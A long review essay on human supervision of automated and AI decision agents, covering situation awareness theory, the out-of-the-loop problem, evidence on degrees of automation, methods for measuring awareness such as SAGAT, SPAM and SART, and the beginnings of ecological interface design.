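# Situation awareness and ecological interface design for human oversight of AI decision agents

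## Why do people lose track of the automated agents they supervise?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and a large part of it concerns people who supervise automation instead of doing a job by hand. Pilots supervise flight computers, and operators in refineries and power plants supervise software that opens and closes valves. Increasingly, the software has learned its behaviour from data, so nobody wrote down the rules it follows. In most of these jobs, the supervisor learns what is going on through a screen.

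People who only watch a machine work gradually stop knowing what it is doing, a problem researchers had described by the early 1980s. Two later frameworks bear on this problem. Situation awareness theory, which the engineer Mica Endsley has developed since the late 1980s, describes what a person needs to know to control something that keeps changing. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed around 1990, is a method for identifying the limits and relationships that govern a piece of work and showing them on the display.

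### What a supervisor has to know

Suppose an air traffic controller is handling fifteen aircraft. A program extrapolates their flight paths and predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other in about four minutes. It proposes turning one of them 20 degrees to the right, and the controller has 30 seconds to accept or reject the turn. The program is a decision agent, a machine that recommends, chooses or carries out actions. Its proposal is called an advisory. The controller is the operator, the person who can accept, change or stop what the agent does.

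Thirty seconds is plenty for someone who already knows the traffic and very little for someone who has to start from nothing. Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, spells out what "knowing the traffic" involves. It has three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the situation. The controller sees where the aircraft are, how high and how fast they fly, and what the program proposes.
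- Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean. The controller grasps that two aircraft are converging and that one of them is short of room on its right.
- Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. The controller can picture the sector in four minutes' time, with the turn and without it.

A controller can read every label correctly (level 1) and still fail to foresee that the turn will send the aircraft towards a third aircraft (level 3).

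The controller has to understand the program as well as the traffic. *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) therefore distinguishes three kinds of awareness. Taskwork awareness covers the world and the system under control, here the aircraft and the weather. Agent awareness covers the machine, including whether it has good data, what its goal is, and whether it can handle the present case. Teamwork awareness covers who is doing what. For example, the controller needs to know whether the program will drop the advisory or send the turn to the pilot itself if the controller lets the 30 seconds run out. A controller who is wrong about this can cause an accident even with a perfect understanding of the traffic.

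Agent awareness matters because the program usually takes fewer factors into account than the operator does. *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, 2017) describes cockpit programs for keeping aircraft apart that account for other traffic but not terrain. Evaluations of such programs found that their reasoning was hidden from pilots, and that pilots disagreed with the advice and trusted it too little or too much. Pilots were left asking why the automation proposed a particular solution, and what would happen if they followed it or didn't.

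Teamwork awareness used to be relatively easy because the division of labour stayed the same and an operator could learn it once. The National Academies committee expects responsibilities to move between person and machine during a task, depending on which is better placed. The operator then also has to keep track of who is doing what, which can change while they are looking elsewhere.

### How monitoring wears awareness away

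In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution to it may be. She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Those tasks include noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over when it has, both of which require knowledge that the operator used to get from doing the job.

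People lose track of automated agents in several ways at once, one of which is through changes in the feedback they receive. A controller who plans every turn issues an instruction, hears the pilot repeat it and watches the aircraft respond. When software does the planning, some of those signals disappear. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists intentional and unintentional changes in feedback among the causes of lost awareness. Automation can also hide a growing fault. If a tank leaks slowly and the control system keeps opening the inlet to hold the level steady, the gauge reads normal until the inlet can open no further. Bainbridge described this as camouflage, in which the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

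People also lose track of automated agents because their attention lapses. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Alarms are the usual remedy, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system isn't working. Making operators keep a log is an old way of forcing them to look at their instruments, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

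Operators become complacent more because they believe the system is working than because they are tired. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of research on complacency, quotes the definition used in US aviation safety reporting, which traces it to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But the assumption can be reasonable. If a program has been right for the last 5,000 advisories, it is probably right again, and a controller with fifteen aircraft has better uses for the attention. This looks like a mistake only on the day the program fails, which is partly why telling operators to be less complacent seems unlikely to help much.

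Even an operator who watches conscientiously loses some awareness of the process, because watching is a different mental activity from deciding. Bainbridge pointed out that people controlling a process remember the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, such as "that one will need to descend soon, after the other has passed". This picture takes time to build, so operators taking over a manually controlled plant would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has made few predictions and no decisions, and so has little of this picture to draw on. If the automation then fails and the operator has 30 seconds to respond, they must act on minimal information.

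People who must take over from automation they have only been monitoring respond more slowly and less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Loss of skill makes this worse over months and years. Manual skills decay without practice, and people find it harder to recall how the process behaves if they don't use that knowledge often. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that supervisors without these skills would also struggle to monitor, because they would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

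Accident records fit this account but don't prove it. One review that Endsley cites found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. But this count leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, and Mulder and colleagues rank air transport, which is highly automated, among the safest ways to travel. Testing whether monitoring itself causes the problem requires experiments that vary the amount of automation and then make it fail.

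### What the experiments found

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules written by its makers, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, they took longer after working with the automation, and the slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness also depended on how much control the person had kept. From this pattern, Endsley and Kiris inferred that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. If they are right, better alarms or reminders to pay attention would leave most of the problem in place.

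Two decades later, Endsley (2017) summarized this line of research in *From Here to Autonomy* as what she called the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. "More automation" can mean automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks. On this view, each gain in reliability also makes the human a worse backup, even though engineers normally treat reliability as a partial solution to the oversight problem.

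The broadest test of the conundrum is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises and defends. The meta-analysis's independent variable was the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does and with how much authority. The work has four stages: filtering the incoming information, combining it into an assessment, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The degree is higher when the machine performs later stages or has more authority within a stage.

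Because the original experiments used very different tasks and rarely reported effect sizes, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by outcome. It treated outcomes as tied where the difference was not statistically significant. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders), and averaged it across experiments.

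| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

So more automation went with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and lower awareness. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence for the routine benefit is solid, but the evidence for lower awareness is weaker than people often assume. Five of the eleven experiments found that awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was Endsley's own study with David Kaber. *Level of Automation Effects on Performance,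 Situation Awareness and Workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way of keeping operators involved. The average effect on awareness only just reached statistical significance, and the average effect on workload just missed it.

The decline was steepest when automation went from only helping people assess the situation to also selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after failure dropped to −0.90. Choosing an action seems to force a person to understand the situation, and people no longer build that understanding when the machine chooses for them. In the controller's case, a program that only highlights the two converging aircraft would be safer than one that proposes the turn.

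The −0.90 figure warrants caution because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a failure. The boundary is plausible and agrees with what Endsley and Kiris concluded about passive processing, but the data are too limited to locate it precisely. Endsley and Kiris had also suggested that intermediate automation might give most of the benefit with few drawbacks, but the meta-analysis did not find a safe intermediate level. In the pooled data, each increase in automation seemed to bring some additional risk.

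A bigger worry is that all but four of the 18 experiments used students, and only three tested experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack model's predictions with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computerised system helped the crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system at three degrees of automation, which were compared with manual operation. Higher degrees of automation did not worsen the crews' handling of faults, and their awareness increased on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

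Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the assistance kept working, so it is unsurprising that the assistance did no harm. They also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators which plant parameters were important at a given moment, because a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, a real effect could have gone undetected, and the operators' own ratings did show a trend towards being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation.

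The first of these objections seems to rule out reading the simulator study as a refutation. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex work in real settings. In a separate reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning urge the field to shift from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. For now, the claim that automation makes people worse at taking over has decent support from laboratory studies but little from control rooms.

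### What changes when the agent learns

Most of these experiments used automation with fixed rules. Endsley's *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* extends Bainbridge's list to systems that learn from data. Endsley argues that Bainbridge's original problems all carry over because they come from the change in the human's role, which is the same however the machine acquired its behaviour. The paper adds five more ironies.

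One of Endsley's five points, that artificial intelligence is still not very intelligent, is now dated. It rests largely on the chatbots of early 2023, which Endsley describes as able only to rephrase the information in their databases and predict likely next words. Systems have since gone far beyond that description. As Endsley words them, the other four problems get worse as the machine becomes more capable.

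The more intelligent and adaptive the system, the less people can understand it. Operators use a mental model, a working idea of how the machine behaves, to direct their attention and form expectations. Rule-based automation has a set of rules they can learn. A learned system has no such list, and often even its developers don't know which features of a situation it relies on, so operators have to build their models from experience and often build them wrongly. If the system is later retrained, that experience goes out of date, and a controller who has spent a year learning when to distrust its advisories may still be judging them by how the old version behaved.

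More capable automation also undermines how people normally compensate for poor awareness. People who think their awareness is poor tend to act cautiously and look for more information. This only works if they can judge their awareness accurately, and a meta-analysis of 37 studies that Endsley cites found a very poor correlation between self-rated and objectively measured awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. Endsley suggests that these findings are compatible, because drivers who are freer to look around may be more aware at some times and less aware at others, and they cannot reliably tell which.

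Another problem is that supervisors cannot see the biases a system inherits from its training data, even though they are supposed to correct for them. People also tend to anchor on what the system proposes and look for information that bears on that proposal, which favours confirming it. A controller who first sees "turn right 20 degrees" asks whether a right turn is acceptable, when an unaided look at the traffic might have suggested a descent. The human is therefore probably a weaker safeguard than an independent check would be.

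The last irony is that making a system's answers easier to read also makes it harder to see which parts need checking. People judge how far to rely on information by cues such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. A system that answers in fluent, confident prose removes most of these cues and presents accurate and inaccurate parts in the same tone.

### Would the work go better without the supervisor?

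The discussion so far is based on the assumption that the operator's awareness is worth protecting, but one could object that it isn't when the automation is very reliable. If the agent outperforms the person, the person's interventions will mostly be mistakes, and even the correct ones take time.

Bainbridge called the task of monitoring a computer's decisions "impossible". The computer is used because it decides better and faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, yet the operator is expected to check that it decides well. The operator cannot check each decision in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the original task, it is unclear why it should be adequate for this one. Bainbridge also described a study in which performance got worse with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions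 anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Hypothetical numbers help show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one advisory in 1,000 is wrong, and the controller catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects one good advisory in 100. Over 100,000 advisories, the controller stops 50 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones. Ignoring delay, supervision is worthwhile only if a bad advisory that gets through does at least 20 times as much harm as a needless rejection. It easily does, since a possible mid-air collision is far worse than a slightly longer route. Now suppose the program improves tenfold, to one error in 10,000, and the controller's catch rate falls to one in ten, as we would expect from the automation conundrum. The controller now stops one bad advisory and still rejects about 1,000 good ones, so the required ratio rises to about 1,000. Better automation weakens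 the case for the supervisor because there are fewer errors to catch and the supervisor catches a smaller share of them.

The usual reply is that error rates from normal operation are the wrong ones to use when judging whether automation needs a supervisor. Mulder and colleagues stress that a flight deck is an open system, exposed to combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and sensor failures that no designer can list in advance. Automation does well in the conditions its designers anticipated, but the errors that justify a supervisor occur outside them. Those errors may come in clusters, since a failed speed sensor can feed bad data to several automated functions at once, and past records are a poor guide to how often they will occur. This argument seems right for aviation but is weaker where the environment is more closed, or where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

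It also justifies supervision only if the supervisor can notice that the situation has gone beyond what the machine can handle. An operator who cannot adds the delay and needless rejections without the benefit, and may serve mainly as someone to blame. For this reason, Bainbridge was willing to take the human out of some loops. Failures that unfold within seconds, with no warning, need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The machine should also shut the plant down by itself when that is simple and cheap.

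The National Academies committee describes a more distant kind of supervision for agents that act too fast or too often for anyone to check each decision. The operator watches the overall pattern and can switch the automation off or change how it behaves, but isn't expected to step in before an error occurs. This removes the need to check each advisory, but the operator still has to recognise when the pattern has gone wrong, which takes understanding and projection over a longer period.

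### Two places to start

If supervision is only as good as the supervisor's understanding of the situation, designers need to know how to support that understanding. Situation awareness and ecological interface design start from different questions. Situation awareness researchers mostly ask what the operator knows. They pause a simulation, question the participants and compare their answers with the actual situation. Mulder and colleagues object that this leaves an earlier question unexamined, namely what there is to know. In their example, an aircraft approaching landing is somewhat too high and somewhat too slow. An experimenter can ask the pilot about height and speed, get two correct answers and record good awareness. But the excess height is energy that the pilot can convert into the missing speed by lowering the nose. The two questions don't test whether the pilot sees this, so a pilot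 who sees only two separate deviations would score the same as one who sees that the extra height can easily make up for the low speed.

The contrast is less stark than Mulder and colleagues suggest, since situation awareness researchers also have systematic methods for listing what an operator in a given role needs to know at each of the three levels. But those methods start from the operator's role, while ecological interface design starts from the physics and purposes of the work, which are the same whether a person or a program is flying the approach.

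## How is situation awareness measured, and does more of it mean better supervision?

A test of situation awareness requires a list of what the operator ought to know. Analysts usually draw up that list through goal-directed task analysis. They ask experienced operators about their goals, break each goal into subgoals, and identify the decisions each subgoal requires. For each decision, they work out what the operator has to perceive, understand and project to make it well.

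Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, applied the method to people guiding 20 simulated robots towards a target while marking hazardous areas for the robots to avoid. The analysis identified six kinds of information the operator needed, including where the working robots were, which areas had become dangerous and which robots were trapped. The researchers used the analysis both to design the display and to write the test questions. This is efficient, but anything the analysis missed would be absent from both, so the test scores wouldn't reveal the omission.

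### From a decision to a question

The air traffic controller's main goal is to keep aircraft safely apart. A smaller goal within it is to resolve the conflict that the program has predicted, and one of the decisions is whether to accept the 20-degree right turn. That decision depends on both the traffic and the program, so an analyst might write questions like these:

| Level | About the traffic | About the program |
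|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | How high is the aircraft that may have to turn? | Which way does the program propose to turn it? |
| 2: understanding | Which other aircraft limits how far it can turn right? | Does the proposal take the storm to the east into account? |
| 3: projecting | If it turns, which aircraft will it pass closest to in the next four minutes? | What will the program do if you haven't answered when the 30 seconds run out? |

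The correct answers about the traffic can come from the simulator, and answers to the other questions can come from the program's logs and design documents. Wrong answers at different levels call for different remedies. A controller who misreads altitudes may need clearer labels, while one who knows every altitude but cannot project the turn may need to see the predicted paths.

An awareness test measures only what its questions cover. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people played a search game with a software agent, and every minute researchers asked them where they and the agent were on the map and how much health each had left. These four questions are all level 1, so a player could have answered them perfectly with no idea what the agent would do next. The researchers used a separate three-question quiz to test whether players could predict the agent's actions.

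Writing good questions also takes a lot of work. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a randomised study of intensive care teams, needed 13 questions for one simulated case and 26 for another. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found the published guidance on goal-directed task analysis largely conceptual and sometimes ambiguous. Deciding what to ask still takes expert judgement, even though the answers can be marked objectively.

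### Three ways of asking

Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. The best known are SAGAT, SPAM and SART, which differ mainly in when the operator answers questions and whether those answers can be wrong.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and question the operator about the situation. Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze and three to six minutes between freezes. They also recommend limiting each freeze to two minutes and asking about 10 to 15 questions. Because the answers are right or wrong, SAGAT can reveal a false belief that the operator holds with complete confidence, and it can show the level at which the operator's understanding fails.

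But SAGAT doesn't give credit for knowing where to look. A controller who has forgotten an aircraft's altitude but could find it in half a second gets the same mark on that question as one who has forgotten the aircraft exists. Nadine Sarter and David Woods also objected in the 1990s that the questions may change the awareness they are supposed to measure. After a question about the storm, for instance, a controller will probably watch it. SAGAT also requires freezing the task, which is impossible with real air traffic. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, therefore tested whether brain measurements could track awareness without stopping the task, including while people monitored automation. Such signals tend to respond to workload and stress too, which makes them hard to interpret on their own.

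In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the screens stay visible. The operator receives one question at a time, can wait for a convenient moment to answer, and is scored on accuracy and speed. A quick answer suggests the operator already knew the information or knew where to find it, so a controller gets credit for remembering where the altitude is displayed.

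However, a slow answer can also mean the operator was busy. Endsley has criticised SPAM because its scores correlate with workload and because operators can postpone questions until they are less busy, which leaves the busiest moments untested. The first criticism is hard to assess because higher workload seems to reduce awareness. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. Even a perfect measure of awareness would therefore correlate somewhat with workload.

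In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves after the task on ten scales from 1 to 7. Three scales cover the demands of the situation (D), such as how complex and changeable it was. Four cover the attention the operator had available (S), such as concentration and spare capacity. Three cover the operator's understanding (U), including the quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is U − (D − S).

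This formula can give different scores to two controllers who report the same understanding. Suppose both rate their understanding at 15 and their available attention at 20, but one had quiet traffic (D = 6) and the other had busy traffic (D = 18). The first scores 29 and the second scores 17. SART is easy to administer and works almost anywhere, including in real operations. But researchers can't use it to tell which fact an operator missed, and people may rate their awareness more generously after doing well at a task than after doing badly.

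### When a rating measures confidence

Endsley argues that self-ratings match objective scores poorly because they reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness. One experiment that Moens and colleagues describe tested this fairly directly, with a questionnaire that checked factual knowledge and asked people how sure they were of their answers. Higher SART scores were associated with greater confidence and lower accuracy.

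*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In the study, 36 participants supervised a coding agent on programming tasks. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it.

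These participants rated their confidence and did not fill in SART, but a SART rating would probably have had the same problem, because someone who doesn't know about a defect has no reason to lower the rating. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, several people said they had recognised their own inattention only when something visibly went wrong. One started checking properly after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Self-ratings are therefore likely to be least informative about silent errors, the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

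Self-ratings sometimes match what people know. Wattearachchi and colleagues found that SAGAT scores correlated with both SART scores and performance among the 31 participants in the robot study. Perhaps people could judge their own performance more easily in that task than when reviewing plausible code. Confidence is also worth measuring in its own right, because the most dangerous supervisors are those who are wrong and sure they are right. Identifying them requires both a factual question and a confidence rating.

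Researchers who report that a display improved "situation awareness" may have measured different things. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured awareness. The instruments used in those nine included SAGAT and a rating of confidence in one's own awareness.

### SAGAT against SPAM

Endsley reviewed the evidence on the two question-based methods and concluded that SAGAT was better. The main measure was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had predicted from theory, such as a difference between two displays.

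| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% (152 studies) | 64% |
| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, as Endsley calculated it | 0.46 | 0.41 |

SAGAT's sensitivity rose to 94% in the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. Moens and colleagues therefore recommend SAGAT as current best practice for tasks that can be paused.

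That recommendation seems reasonable, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Endsley invented SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The sensitivity figures also depend on the assumption that the expected differences existed, so if SAGAT correctly finds that a new display didn't improve awareness, the result counts against SAGAT.

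The correlations with performance have a more serious problem. Endsley averaged only those that were positive and statistically significant or nearly so, and treated the rest as irrelevant. Endsley reasoned that not every piece of knowledge is relevant to every measure of performance, which is true, since knowing an aircraft's altitude needn't help a controller talk to pilots more quickly. Each paper also got full marks for "predictiveness" if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, however many others it had tested.

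Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reanalyzed 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail. Only 117 of these had passed the significance filter. With all of them included, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. They also calculated that, with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants (the median in these papers), a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. A paper that runs three such tests has a 79% chance of at least one significant result, which is enough to earn full marks. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without enough detail to include them.

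### What a correlation of 0.26 means

A broader meta-analysis, based on a systematic search of the literature, found a similar average correlation, 0.26. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, collected 678 correlations from 77 papers, which used ten measures of awareness. The plausible range for individual correlations ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covered 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

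If both scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.26 means that when two operators are picked at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 70% at the top of the range (0.60) and about 45% at the bottom (−0.15), where the operator with the lower awareness score would perform better slightly more often.

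Suppose a new display raises awareness by one standard deviation, an excellent result that would lift the average operator above about 84% of people using the old display. Even if the correlation is entirely causal, performance would rise by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would lift the average operator above about 60% of people using the old display. Some of the correlation probably isn't causal, since skilled operators are likely to be both more aware and better at the job. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that interventions that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revising.

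The 0.26 correlation may also understate how much awareness matters. A test with a handful of questions is a noisy measure, and noise weakens correlations. If half the variation in awareness scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.26. More importantly, these studies cover all kinds of tasks, and many don't involve supervising automation. If the controller's program is right 999 times in 1,000, a controller who accepts every advisory without looking will perform almost as well on average as one who understands the traffic completely. The difference appears when the program is wrong, and an average over hundreds of correlations is weak evidence about those cases, in either direction.

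So more awareness seems to go with better performance, but the link is too weak for an awareness score to serve as a measure of good supervision. To find out whether a display helps people catch bad advisories, a designer should include some in the test and count how many the participants catch.

### Is the concept circular?

Some critics object to the concept itself. John Flach warned in 1995 that situation awareness invites circular explanations. Suppose a controller accepts a turn that sends one aircraft towards another. Investigators infer from this that the controller had lost situation awareness. If they then use that loss to explain why the controller accepted the turn, the explanation adds nothing to what they already knew.

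Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly in 2004 that situation awareness is a folk model, a familiar-sounding label that takes the place of an explanation. A proper explanation would break the controller's mistake into more specific processes, such as where the controller looked and what they remembered or expected. They also argued that the label is so flexible that no observation could disprove a claim about it.

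Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness and distinguish it from attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance. With SAGAT, for example, researchers compare the controller's answers with the actual positions of the aircraft before anyone knows whether the controller will make a mistake.

Endsley replied that awareness is a state of knowledge, separate from the decision and action that follow it. Good awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Controllers can choose badly despite being well informed, or succeed by luck when they aren't. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a SAGAT study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' awareness, but mission performance remained suboptimal, partly because the pilots hadn't yet adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

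These replies seem to answer the claim that the concept is circular by definition. The low correlations are further evidence against it, since situation awareness and performance would correlate almost perfectly if they were two names for the same thing.

Flach's objection still holds for accident reports, because usually nobody questioned the operator before the accident. "Loss of situation awareness" may then only describe the bad outcome, and Dekker has warned that the phrase can become a way of blaming people with hindsight.

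The charge that no observation could count against the theory also still partly holds. The claim that awareness makes good performance more likely is testable only if it implies something about how much more likely and in which tasks. When awareness goes up and performance doesn't, researchers can always say afterwards that tactics hadn't caught up or that they measured the wrong kind of performance. Sometimes this will be true, as it may have been for the fighter pilots. But if researchers count only the correlations they expected, the theory can't fail. They could avoid this by stating in advance which knowledge should affect which decision, for example that controllers who know about the storm will reject turns towards it more often than controllers who don't.

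### Awareness spread across people and machines

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues have argued since 2006 that situation awareness belongs to the whole system of people, instruments and software, and that researchers should look for it there. They call this theory distributed situation awareness. For example, pilots can't remember everything about an aircraft's state, and don't need to, because instruments, computers and checklists hold much of that information and provide it when needed. Different parts of the system can represent the same situation differently, provided that these representations are compatible and information gets where it is needed in time.

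This disagreement affects measurement because most measures are based on a particular model of awareness, as Salmon and colleagues observe in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. SAGAT, for example, is based on Endsley's. Researchers who take the distributed view often draw a propositional network instead, which maps the pieces of information in use during a task and the connections between them. They can then trace who or what held each piece and where it went.

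Suppose the controller accepts the right turn without knowing that a military zone on that side is about to become active. A colleague who coordinates with neighbouring sectors took a call about the zone two minutes earlier, and the program's database also lists it. SAGAT would record a wrong answer from the controller, which might suggest more training or a clearer map. A propositional network would show that the colleague and the database both had the information, but that it reached neither the controller nor the calculation behind the advisory. The remedy would then be to pass it on automatically. The network's account seems closer to how failures happen in a team that supervises several agents.

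The distributed approach is much less developed as a way of measuring oversight. Moens and colleagues found few tools for assessing a whole system, and studies that stressed system-level awareness mostly modelled it without measuring it directly. A network also doesn't provide an obvious score for comparing two displays.

When one person has the authority to accept or reject a recommendation, the test should still be what that person knows. Information about the military zone doesn't improve safety if it stays in a database while the controller has 30 seconds to decide. A network is most useful for finding out why the controller didn't have that information.

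## How does ecological interface design decide what to put on the screen?

Ecological interface design began as an attempt to help people handle situations that no operator has met before. Goal-directed task analysis is of little use in those situations because it starts from experienced operators' accounts of the decisions they make.

The work started in the 1960s at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where researchers wanted to make nuclear plants more reliable. They first studied equipment failures, then realised they had to study the operators too. The engineer Jens Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport. The errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. In ordinary conditions, experienced operators could often make up for a poor display.

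About twenty years later, Rasmussen and Kim Vicente turned this finding into a design method. Rasmussen and Vicente (1989), in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argued that human errors are not random events that better training could remove. Many come from the same mechanisms by which people learn and adapt, so a display should also help people recover from errors. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, then set out the theory in full, starting from three kinds of event:

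- Familiar events happen often, and operators know from experience how to handle them.
- Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, but designers have prepared a procedure or an automatic response.
- Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are rare, and nobody has prepared anything, so operators have to improvise.

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed that a display should show the relationships between a plant's variables that hold as long as the plant is working normally. They call these relationships constraints, and the constraints result from how the plant is built and what it is for. Designers had usually chosen a set of possible faults and displayed what an operator would need to diagnose each one, which cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Any fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see the constraints can notice even an unforeseen fault. Because nobody knows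 beforehand which constraint will break, the display has to include all those that matter to the plant's goals, along with every variable involved in them.

Conventional control rooms gave each sensor its own indicator and left operators to work out how the readings were related. To show how hard this is, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, imagined someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person can't see the shoe and has to rely on 15 gauges, which show three coordinates each for the shoe, the two laces and the two arms. A child who can see the shoe can tie it, but someone relying on the gauges would struggle to notice even a snapped lace.

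The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. A driver can see, without calculating anything, which stretch of road ahead is safe to enter. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018) that early ecological displays were meant to give operators a similar view of processes that nobody can see directly, such as the flow of energy through a power plant.

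### The abstraction hierarchy

To find the constraints, designers describe the work domain, which is the system under control with its purposes and limits. They describe it in an abstraction hierarchy, a set of levels that runs from the system's purposes down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen found five levels useful for industrial processes, though the number and content of the levels can differ in other domains.

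In a tank that supplies warm water, for example, cold water enters through an inlet valve, a heater warms it, and the warm water leaves through an outlet valve.

| Level | What it describes | In the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 7 kg of water per second at 30°C |
| Abstract function | The laws and flows that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy |
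| Generalised function | The processes that have to happen | Feeding, storing, heating and releasing water |
| Physical function | The equipment and what it can do | Inlet valve, tank, 1,000 kW heater, outlet valve |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | Heater at the base of the tank, outlet pipe behind a wall |

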